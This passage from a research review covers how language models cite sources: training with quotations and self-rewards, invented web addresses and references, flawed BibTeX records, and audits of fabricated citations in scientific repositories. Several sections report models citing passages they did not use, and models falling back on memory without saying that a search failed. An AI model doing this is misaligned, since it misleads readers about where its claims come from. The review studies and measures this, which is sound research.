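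The model first learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. People then compared pairs of its answers about 21,500 times, with instructions to favor relevant, coherent answers supported by trustworthy references. A separate reward model learned to predict their preferences. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

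The extracts let raters judge an answer without researching the subject themselves. But the raters saw only the passages the model selected, so this training can also reward a convincing extract even when other parts of the page contradict it.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that had to back each answer with a word-for-word quotation. While the model was writing a quotation, the system allowed only text that matched a retrieved document, so the model could not invent one. Raters found the answer plausible and the quotation sufficient to verify it for 80% of questions in a set of factual queries and 67% in a set that asked for explanations. Menick and colleagues warn that a quotation can support a false claim, because web pages contain errors. They also do not try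 to guarantee that the quotation was the reason the model made the claim.

### A reward from the model's own probabilities

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) replaced human ratings with a test that the model can run on itself. Each sentence in the supplied text is numbered, and the model cites these numbers after each statement. If a citation is necessary, removing the cited sentences should make the statement less probable. If it is sufficient, the statement should stay probable when the model sees only those sentences.

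Let r be the statement, C the full text and E the cited sentences. The two scores are

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

When the scores are added, the term for the full text cancels:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.20 with the full text, 0.02 without the cited sentences and 0.16 with those sentences alone. Removing the cited sentences lowers the natural log of the probability by 2.30 (the drop), and keeping only those sentences changes it by −0.22 (the hold). The reward is the sum of the two, 2.08.

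Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another team had already trained on 45,000 examples with citations. For each statement, they sampled ten citations and kept the one with the highest reward. In one example, a statement about privacy law drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306 of a government report. The model first cited 303, 305 and 306, which had a reward of 0.547. The method replaced this citation with the correct three sentences, which had a reward of 0.578.

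They also trained the model to choose better citations without this extra sampling. For each of 2,000 questions, they paired the original answer with a copy that had improved citations, and trained the model to prefer the copy. GPT-4o judged the results on five sets of questions about long documents, using F1, which combines citation precision and recall.

| Method | Average citation F1 |
|---|---|
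| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Preference training | 77.9 |
| Preference training, then best of ten | 79.1 |

The answers themselves were about as accurate after preference training as before (69.8 against 69.6).

The reward tended to favor citations slightly longer than the originals. A model trained directly on the best-scoring citations learned to cite more sentences, and its F1 on one question set fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by padding the shorter originals with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished the better answer, and F1 on that set rose to 71.5. But with 8,000 training questions instead of 2,000, citations again grew much longer and F1 dropped to 64.4.

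Statements that the model already knows are harder to handle. If a statement's probability is 0.18 without the cited sentences and 0.19 with only those sentences, the reward is only 0.05. This near-zero reward indicates that the sentences made little difference, but the method keeps the highest-scoring citation and sets no minimum score, so the statement still gets a citation.

### Whether the cited work exists

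Search lowers the rate of invented sources but doesn't eliminate them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited. They counted an address as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, the share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% to 13.3% across the systems. They describe these rates as lower bounds, but the measure could also overcount, since a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as invented.

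The pooled rate of invented addresses was 10.7% for two deep research agents and 4.8% for eight models that used search more simply. The difference comes entirely from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3% and supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the pooled rate for the simpler systems, so deep research doesn't necessarily produce more invented addresses.

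Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that checks web addresses, and let them correct their answers. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The paper also reports that 1.8% of the addresses in GPT-5.1's final answers were invented, which is inconsistent with 0.6%.) The tool could not classify another 10–20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

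Even with retrieval, a model can still invent scholarly references. *What Should I Cite?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a model predicts the references of a real computer-science paper. In one task, the model receives the title and abstract and lists the works that the paper probably cites. In the other, it fills in a citation missing from the text. A search program can give the model five or ten papers from a collection of about 554,000.

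| Model | Nonexistent references without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.8% | 11.5% |
| 30-billion-parameter model trained for the task | 17.4% | 4.9% |

Much of this improvement may come from retrieval adding real titles to the lists, without making the model any more careful about the others. The prompt requires an exact number of titles, and the main tests score lists of 20 and 40, so a model with ten retrieved papers has to supply the rest from memory. If GPT-5 copied ten real titles and supplied the other ten from memory with its old rate of fabrication, 11.9% of a 20-title list would be nonexistent. The measured rate was slightly higher.

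Even with retrieval, the models found few of the papers the authors had cited. GPT-5's top 20 titles covered 6.1% of the real reference list without retrieval and 7.1% with ten retrieved papers, and the specially trained model reached 7.6%. The search program was a limiting factor, since its own top 20 results covered only 9.7%. The score is also strict, because another paper could often have served equally well.

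### What copying identifiers guarantees

A system can nearly rule out fabrication if the model never writes references itself. The librarian aarontay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes one such design for academic search tools. The database gives each passage a unique code, and the model writes its answer with codes in place of references. An ordinary program then rejects any code that doesn't belong to a retrieved passage and replaces the valid ones with records from the database, so the model has no opportunity to make up an author or a page number.

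The record can still be wrong if the database is wrong, for example because it has merged a preprint with the published version. The check also can't detect when the model puts a code after a sentence that the passage doesn't support. If a passage reports a benefit in mice and the model writes that the treatment works in people, the code is valid and the record may be correct. A valid code doesn't show that the model used the passage, either. Limiting a model to real titles had the same weakness in the experiments on internal citation.

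This design needs a fixed collection in which every entry corresponds to a real work. A general search assistant has to assemble the record from whatever pages it finds on the open web.

### Whether the record is correct

Rao and Callison-Burch measured how well search assistants assemble such records. They chose 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and divided them into popular papers, little-cited papers and papers from 2025 and 2026. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, each paper's title and at least its first author, and asked for its BibTeX record. The models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of records were entirely correct.

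| Field | All papers | Popular | Little-cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of publication | 91.1% | 99.4% | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| First author | 91.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Venue | 87.6% | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
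| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.5% | 59.3% |

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search, but the models searched for 97.4% of the papers, so they usually had something to copy from. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 papers, 48 of them popular, and still got 85.1% of the citation fields right for those papers.

The drop in accuracy for recent papers is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because new papers are also harder to find on the web. GPT-5 got 59.7% of fields right for AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026, although both groups appeared after its stated knowledge cutoff of October 2024. Memory can't easily explain that difference, and Rao and Callison-Burch attribute it to search indexing. They also note that researchers using the companies' search tools can't tell whether a model copied a field from a page or recalled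 it. The gap between popular papers (92.7% of fields correct) and little-cited ones (82.0%) is better evidence for memory, though popular papers also have more web pages.

Clibib, a program that fetches citation records from publishers and scholarly databases, made models' citation records more accurate in two setups. In the first, GPT-5 and Claude could call clibib while searching. The share of fields they got right rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong. In the second, each of three models finished its record first, and a program then fetched the database's record and prompted the model to revise its own record against it. Field accuracy rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, the share of fully correct records rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of correct fields became wrong.

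Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the improvement to separating search from revision, but the two versions also differed in how they found the paper. A model that used clibib during its search had to find the right DOI or address itself. In the two-step version, the printed procedure takes the DOI or address from the benchmark's own data on the paper. That would explain why GPT-5 corrected 57.1% of the fields it had taken from a different paper when it used the two-step version, and 15.1% when it used the other. Someone who knew only a title and an author would probably see a smaller improvement.

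Copying a record directly may work better than asking a model to revise one. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2026 study by Szeider of 104 computer-science papers, in which 82.7% of records were fully correct when exported straight from a database, compared with 28.2% when using web search alone.

### Whether the source supports the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the reports of 14 models working as deep research agents on 130 questions. A program paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts stated there. The table shows results for six of the models.

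| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

These links nearly always led to a page on the right topic, but the page often did not contain the claim. GPT-5.4's links were all valid, yet it had one of the lower support rates, so a low rate of invented sources is a poor guide to whether the sources support a report's claims.

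The scoring probably made the support rates too low. It treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, including any that the citation was not meant to support. The judge also marked uncertain cases as unsupported. The relevance judge read at most 5,000 characters of a page, and if the support judge had the same limit, it would have missed evidence further down.

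As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searching, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 78.6% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.0% to 57.9%, though the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues think the models become overloaded and mix up facts from different sources. The scoring rule could also explain some of the decline, if longer research leads to reports with more uncited sentences before each citation. Scoring only the sentence that carries the citation would show how much of the decline remains.

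### Whether the model used the source

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced the model to write it. A model asked for the capital of Germany may produce the answer from its training, then find a document that says "Berlin" and cite it. That citation looks the same as a faithful one. The researchers call this post-rationalization and report that it affected up to 57% of citations in their experiment.

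Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models answer from retrieved passages or from memory by changing the passages. For example, if the passages give 1937 as the year a bridge opened, they change every mention to 1962 and ask the question again. A model that answers 1962 used the passages, and one that still answers 1937 used its memory. The smallest model they tested, with 0.5 billion parameters, answered from memory in only 1.2% of cases and rarely cited anything. The table covers the four largest models.

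| Model | Answered from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

These models cited a passage about as often when they had ignored the passages as when they had used them. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) swapped internal activity between runs of Llama-3.1-8B to find the parts that determine whether it adds a citation. Whether it did so depended heavily on shallow cues, such as whether a passage mentions the same person or thing as the answer.

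The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the dates. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model may be right to reject a passage that dates a modern bridge to the 1700s, so the experiment measures resistance to false documents as well as reliance on memory. The smaller changes are probably closer to ordinary use.

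Rejecting a bad source is dishonest only if the model then cites it as support. In about a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5-14B, the answer gave both the passage's date and the date the model remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong, which told the reader about the conflict. The other models almost never answered this way.

Abbas and colleagues also argue that checking whether a passage supports a claim can't reveal post-rationalization, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This is convincing for ordinary documents, but it doesn't explain their own result, in which a standard support checker did no better than chance. They had removed the true date from the passages, so none of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 memory answers matched the passage the model cited. A checker that compared the dates would have caught all 35, so the result is better evidence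 that standard support checkers overlook wrong dates.

The best alternative, which compared the model's probabilities for the disputed date with and without the passages, had an average AUC of 0.79. Signals based on removing passages, including the two that make up SelfCite's reward, scored between 0.59 and 0.67. Even the best alternative is hard to use, because most answers come from the passages. If 80 of 1,000 answers came from memory, a detector that caught 70% of them and wrongly flagged 25% of the rest would flag 56 answers correctly and 230 wrongly.

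### What models do when retrieval fails

GopherCite could decline to answer when its reward model gave its best answer a low score. When it declined about a third of the factual questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose to 90%, from 80% when it answered everything. Out of 1,000 questions, answering all of them would give 800 good answers and 200 bad ones, while declining a third would give about 600 good and 67 bad. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, where a good answer earns one point, declining is worthwhile if a wrong answer loses three points (about 400 points against 200) but not if it loses one (about 533 against 600). The reward model's score was therefore informative, but using it to avoid about 133 bad answers also meant withholding about 200 good ones.

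Later systems behave less consistently. In the BibTeX study, the models usually left a field blank when they got it wrong. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing and 1.8% contained something invented. A blank DOI is a kind of abstention, and readers can notice it far more easily than a false one. However, the requests named real papers, so the models rarely had reason to say that no source existed.

When a search returns nothing useful, models can fall back on memory without saying so. Zheng and colleagues replaced all the retrieved papers with irrelevant ones, and GPT-5's coverage of the real reference list fell to 5.5%, slightly worse than with no retrieval. The prompt still required a full list, so the model could not report that the search had failed. OpenAI's test with a disabled search tool, described earlier, is more direct evidence because the models were free to mention the problem. GPT-5.6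 Sol mentioned it much less reliably than GPT-6 Astra.

None of this makes citations calibrated. The models in the study by Onweller and colleagues gave supported and unsupported claims the same kind of link, and Abbas and colleagues found that the model cited passages at nearly the same rate whether or not it had used them. Researchers could test calibration directly by asking a search assistant how likely each cited page is to support its claim, then comparing the stated probabilities with a reader's judgments. The test should include questions for which the search returns only irrelevant pages, where a calibrated system would give low probabilities or cite nothing.

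Calibration matters partly because citations may make readers more trusting. Wallat and colleagues warn of misplaced trust in post-rationalized citations, and Onweller and colleagues warn that working links may give a false sense of security. Both warnings are plausible, but neither study measured readers' trust. Researchers could test this by showing people the same answers with supporting citations, irrelevant citations or none, and recording which claims they believe and which links they open.

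### Whether retrieval makes the training data irrelevant

If a system looks up every work and copies its record from a database, it doesn't matter how often the model saw that record in training. Rare works become as easy to cite as famous ones, new papers can be cited as soon as they enter the database, and a learned habit of completing references does no harm because the model never writes the references itself. On this argument, developers should work on better search instead of worrying about reference lists in the training data.

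The argument is sound for a closed academic database with copied identifiers, but many people use models in other ways. Some applications have no search tool, and a model that has one may not use it. In the BibTeX study, GPT-5 did not search for 12.2% of the popular papers. Searches can also fail, and 11.1% of the lookups that GPT-5 and Claude made with clibib found no record, rising to 14.7% for recent papers. A web search can also return misleading pages. A free version of ChatGPT told aarontay that a nonexistent paper was real and pointed to a page that had cited it.

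In all these cases, the system relies at least partly on what the model remembers, so it still matters how often a record appears in the training data and whether the model tends to guess. But cleaning reference lists would probably do little to improve the support rates that Onweller and colleagues measured. The errors in that study are about what a page says, and they occur after the system has found a real page on the right topic.

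## Whether invented references are returning to the training data

Authors publish some of the references that models invent, and developers train new models on published papers. The fear is that this creates a loop. After an author prints an invented reference unchecked, search indexes could list the work because a paper cites it, and other authors could copy the entry. A later training corpus would then contain the invented record several times, in the same form as real ones, and a model trained on it could recall the work as real. Researchers have measured the first steps of this loop much better than the last step, in which a new model recalls the invented work.

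### Counting invented references in four repositories

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest audit, which covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN (working papers, mainly in the social sciences) and PubMed Central (biomedical articles). The researchers searched for each title in two open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in spelling. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic works, such as news articles, and to repair titles that the software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% of the references unmatched, and they looked those up in Google Scholar.

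Many references that fail such a search are to real works, so Zhao and colleagues didn't try to classify each one. They estimated how far the unmatched rate had risen since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while holding the mix of journals and other venues constant. If εₜ is the rise by month t and Rₜ is the number of references that month, the estimated number of invented references is

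Nₜ = Rₜ · εₜ

By August 2025, the rise was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. That comes to about 12,700 invented references in one month, nearly two-thirds of them in PubMed Central. The data ended in August, so the researchers' total of 146,932 for 2025 includes a projection for the rest of the year, based on an exponential curve fitted to the monthly counts.

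The method attributes the whole rise to language models, and two checks support this. Students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each repository, and the share that did not exist agreed with the estimates. Fields on arXiv with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had higher rates of invented references (r = 0.44).

### Why an audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower count in a letter in *The Lancet*, which beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* quotes. They scanned about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. Among the 97.1 million references they verified, they found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026 (up to 18 February).

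The different years and repositories covered by the two audits explain only part of the gap. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% in August 2025 implies roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues report 51 per 10,000 papers in the same archive for the last quarter of 2025.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from which references Topaz and colleagues checked. They included only the 77% with a PubMed identifier, a number assigned to a single record in the PubMed database. They retrieved each record and flagged the reference if the details did not match. An invented work has no PubMed identifier of its own, so this method can find it only if the reference includes another paper's identifier. Other invented references would fall into the excluded 23%, along with websites and books. Three reviewers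 judged that 91% of a sample of flagged references were fabricated, but the researchers did not measure how many fabricated references the method missed.

The two audits also define fabrication differently. Topaz and colleagues counted a loosely worded title of a real paper as an error rather than a fabrication. In the other audit, a title that differed too much from the real one would stay unmatched, so any increase in garbled titles since 2022 would raise the estimate.

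That estimate also leaves out some of the invented references that matter most for training. According to the *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a work counted as real if Google Scholar had a citation-only entry for it with at least three citations, or if at least three records mentioned its title. This rule keeps real works that are missing from the databases from being counted as invented, but an invented reference that several papers have copied would also count as real.

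### Audits of conference papers

*GhostCite* includes a benchmark of models and an audit of 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. A program flagged 2,530 citations whose titles it could not match, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them. They found 603 citations to untraceable works and 136 with seriously wrong details. The share of papers with at least one such citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. People made such errors before chatbots, so language models can't account for all of the 2025 figure.

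In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran a program called RefChecker on papers from four conferences and found a higher rate. RefChecker classed at least two references as likely inventions in about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security. GPTZero's scan of NeurIPS papers from the same year, the source of Ansari's 100 examples, found invented references in only 53 of 4,841 papers. RefChecker also counts references with a real title but a substantially wrong list of authors, whereas the *GhostCite* program compares only titles.

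Other audits cover narrower fields. Han, Manoharan and colleagues, in *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, examined papers on AI in education and related subjects. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

| Audit | Papers | What counts | Share of papers affected |
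|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, early 2026 | Work not found, though the reference has a PubMed identifier | 0.36% |
| Ansari | NeurIPS, 2025 | Probable invention, confirmed by GPTZero's staff | 1.1% |
| *GhostCite* | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | Untraceable work or seriously wrong details | 1.61% |
| Han and colleagues | AI in education and related fields, 2023–2025 | Reference that the researchers could not verify | 2.16% |
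| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | No such work, or substantially wrong authors | About 5% (two or more references) |

### How much one appearance matters

Even the largest count of invented references is small compared with the number of real ones. Zhao and colleagues used a 10% sample of PubMed Central. Scaling that sample up gives about 285 million references in the four repositories since 2020, so the 146,932 invented ones would be about one in 1,900. A model that reproduced this mix would give an invented reference about 0.05% of the time. The best model in the *GhostCite* benchmark did so 14.23% of the time, so models must produce nearly all of their false references in some way other than repeating invented ones from the training data.

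Most invented references probably appear only once, because models seldom invent the same work twice. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser found that nearly all titles given by three or more models were real. Recall depends heavily on repetition, so a later model should rarely memorise an invented reference that appears in only one paper.

An invented reference in a preprint can enter the training data a second time when the paper is published. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained. A corpus with both versions would contain each of those references twice, unless deduplication removed one of the papers.

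Invented references could also affect a model that never recalls a specific one. The real people named as authors in invented references had 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable real references. Training on invented references could therefore add to models' existing bias towards famous names. With one reference in 1,900 invented, the effect would probably be slight, although it could be larger in a corpus built mainly from recent working papers.

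### Invented works that gathered citations

An invented reference is more dangerous to training once other papers copy it. This seems uncommon at the conferences studied in *GhostCite*, where only nine invalid titles appeared in three or more of the 56,381 papers. The most frequent, in 16 papers, was a wrong title for a real paper about AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust. Google Scholar lists 220 citations under the wrong title. *GhostCite* traces the error to the citation export button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, so it could spread without a language model. In the accompanying survey, 41.5% of researchers said they copied BibTeX entries without checking them.

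A fictitious paper, "The art of writing a scientific article", has collected far more citations. The statistician Pieter Kroonenberg noticed it as a sample reference in the author guidelines for an Elsevier journal. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) report that nearly 400 publications had cited it. In a follow-up, *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), Harzing puts the number at about 500 and blames careless writing and poor quality control, particularly in conference proceedings. A page from Rutgers University (2020) gives Google Scholar's count as 1,180. That is close to the level at which Niimi saw almost verbatim recall of real papers. Nearly all of the fictitious paper's citations must have come from people.

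A more recent case is harder to interpret. Ben Williamson, who studies education at the University of Edinburgh, found papers citing an article that he never wrote. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* summarises his post about how the citation spread. The invented article, "Education Governance and Datafication", is credited to him and Nelli Piattoeva, a real co-author of his. aarontay counted 43 citations to it in Google Scholar, including some in papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Those papers came from poor-quality sources, so their dates may be wrong.

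The 43 citations could have come from authors copying one another or from models repeatedly inventing the same reference. A later study, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, argues that models build this reference from real authors, journals and keywords in predictable ways. If so, a model could produce it even if it were not in the training data, and its reappearance would not be evidence that invented references are returning to that data.

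Google Scholar makes invented references easier to copy because it can create an entry for a work that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that such citation-only entries have grown steeply since 2024, and they suggest that invented works are becoming part of the bibliographic record. But their count includes titles that appear in only one indexed paper, which may be where the invented reference first appeared. The growth therefore shows that invented works are becoming easier to find, but it doesn't show how often other authors copy them.

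### A nonsense phrase that models learned

A scanning error offers a partial parallel. When two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews* were digitised, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next, as Gizmodo explains. This produced "vegetative electron microscopy", which is not a real technique. According to the AI Incident Database, a translation error between Farsi and English put the phrase into papers published in 2017 and 2019. By February 2025, Retraction Watch (2025) had found nearly two dozen articles that used it or a close variant.

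Researchers at Queensland University of Technology gave language models passages from the 1950s papers to see whether they would continue with the phrase. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that GPT-3 produced the phrase but older models did not. The researchers concluded that it had probably entered the training data through Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The AI Incident Database lists GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 among the later models that may reproduce it.

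This is good evidence that a model can learn a rare error from published text and that the error can persist in later models. It is weaker evidence about references. The researchers supplied the words that came before the phrase in the original papers, and in the experiments on internal citation, models recalled a title far better from its original surroundings than from a question. A false reference is also much longer than the three-word phrase and contains arbitrary numbers, so a model would probably need more copies to learn it.

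### Testing for a learned invention

No one seems to have shown a model reproducing an invented reference that it learned from its training data. aarontay thinks that old phantom references are too rare in training text to have much influence, but knows of no study that tested this. He suggests checking whether known phantoms appear in models' answers more often than in the scholarly literature.

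A test would have to distinguish invented references that a model memorized from ones it guessed. Researchers could choose invented references that appear in an open corpus, count the copies of each, and write control references that combine equally plausible names and keywords but appear nowhere in the corpus. If a model trained on the corpus produced the references from the corpus more often than the controls, and produced those with many copies most often, it would probably have learned them.

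The Elsevier example would suit such a test because a model given the title and authors could hardly guess that the record ends with volume 163, issue 2, pages 51–59. But some copies in the corpus would come from author guidelines that present the reference as a sample, or from articles that expose it as fictitious. Researchers should therefore also ask the model for sources on scientific writing, to see whether it recommends the paper as real.

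### Filtering references against citation databases

Developers could check each reference against a citation database before training and delete any that have no match. Russinovich and colleagues report that checking one conference's papers cost about $0.04 each. At that price, checking the roughly 84 million academic documents in Olmo 3's training mix would cost about $3.4 million. Checking only papers published since 2023 would cost much less and still cover nearly all the references that chatbots could have invented.

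A filter that automatically deleted flagged citations would remove many sound references. Of the 2,530 citations that the *GhostCite* program flagged, 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to non-academic sources such as websites. The filter would have deleted about 24 of these for every 10 invalid citations. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, confirmed only 30 invented references among 464 candidates. Poor text extraction can cause even more sound references to be flagged, as the corrected count in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* showed.

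False alarms matter less when citations are filtered from training data than when an editor accuses an author. The 1,791 sound citations wrongly flagged were fewer than one in a thousand of those in the *GhostCite* audit, so a model would lose little if they were removed. However, they would tend to refer to obscure or poorly indexed works, whose records models already recall badly.

The phantom references that a filter keeps depend on the database it checks. A filter that accepted Google Scholar's citation-only entries would keep the phantoms that other papers have copied most. According to aarontay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to create entries for unmatched references, so they would be safer. But a loose matching rule could still link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title.

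Comparing titles alone would also miss a real title with invented authors. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example in which the title and venue were correct but every author was wrong. Checking authors as well would catch this error, but the check would have to allow for initials, changed names and shortened author lists.

Some references contain too little information for a filter to search for. Zhao and colleagues excluded 18.2% of references because they had no title. Other mentions of invented works appear in running text or on web pages, where search assistants can find them even without retraining. Deleting every mention of a known invented work would also remove the articles that warn about it. The researchers who traced "vegetative electron microscopy" point out in an article published by the ADM+S Centre that a filter for the phrase would delete their own explanation of the error.
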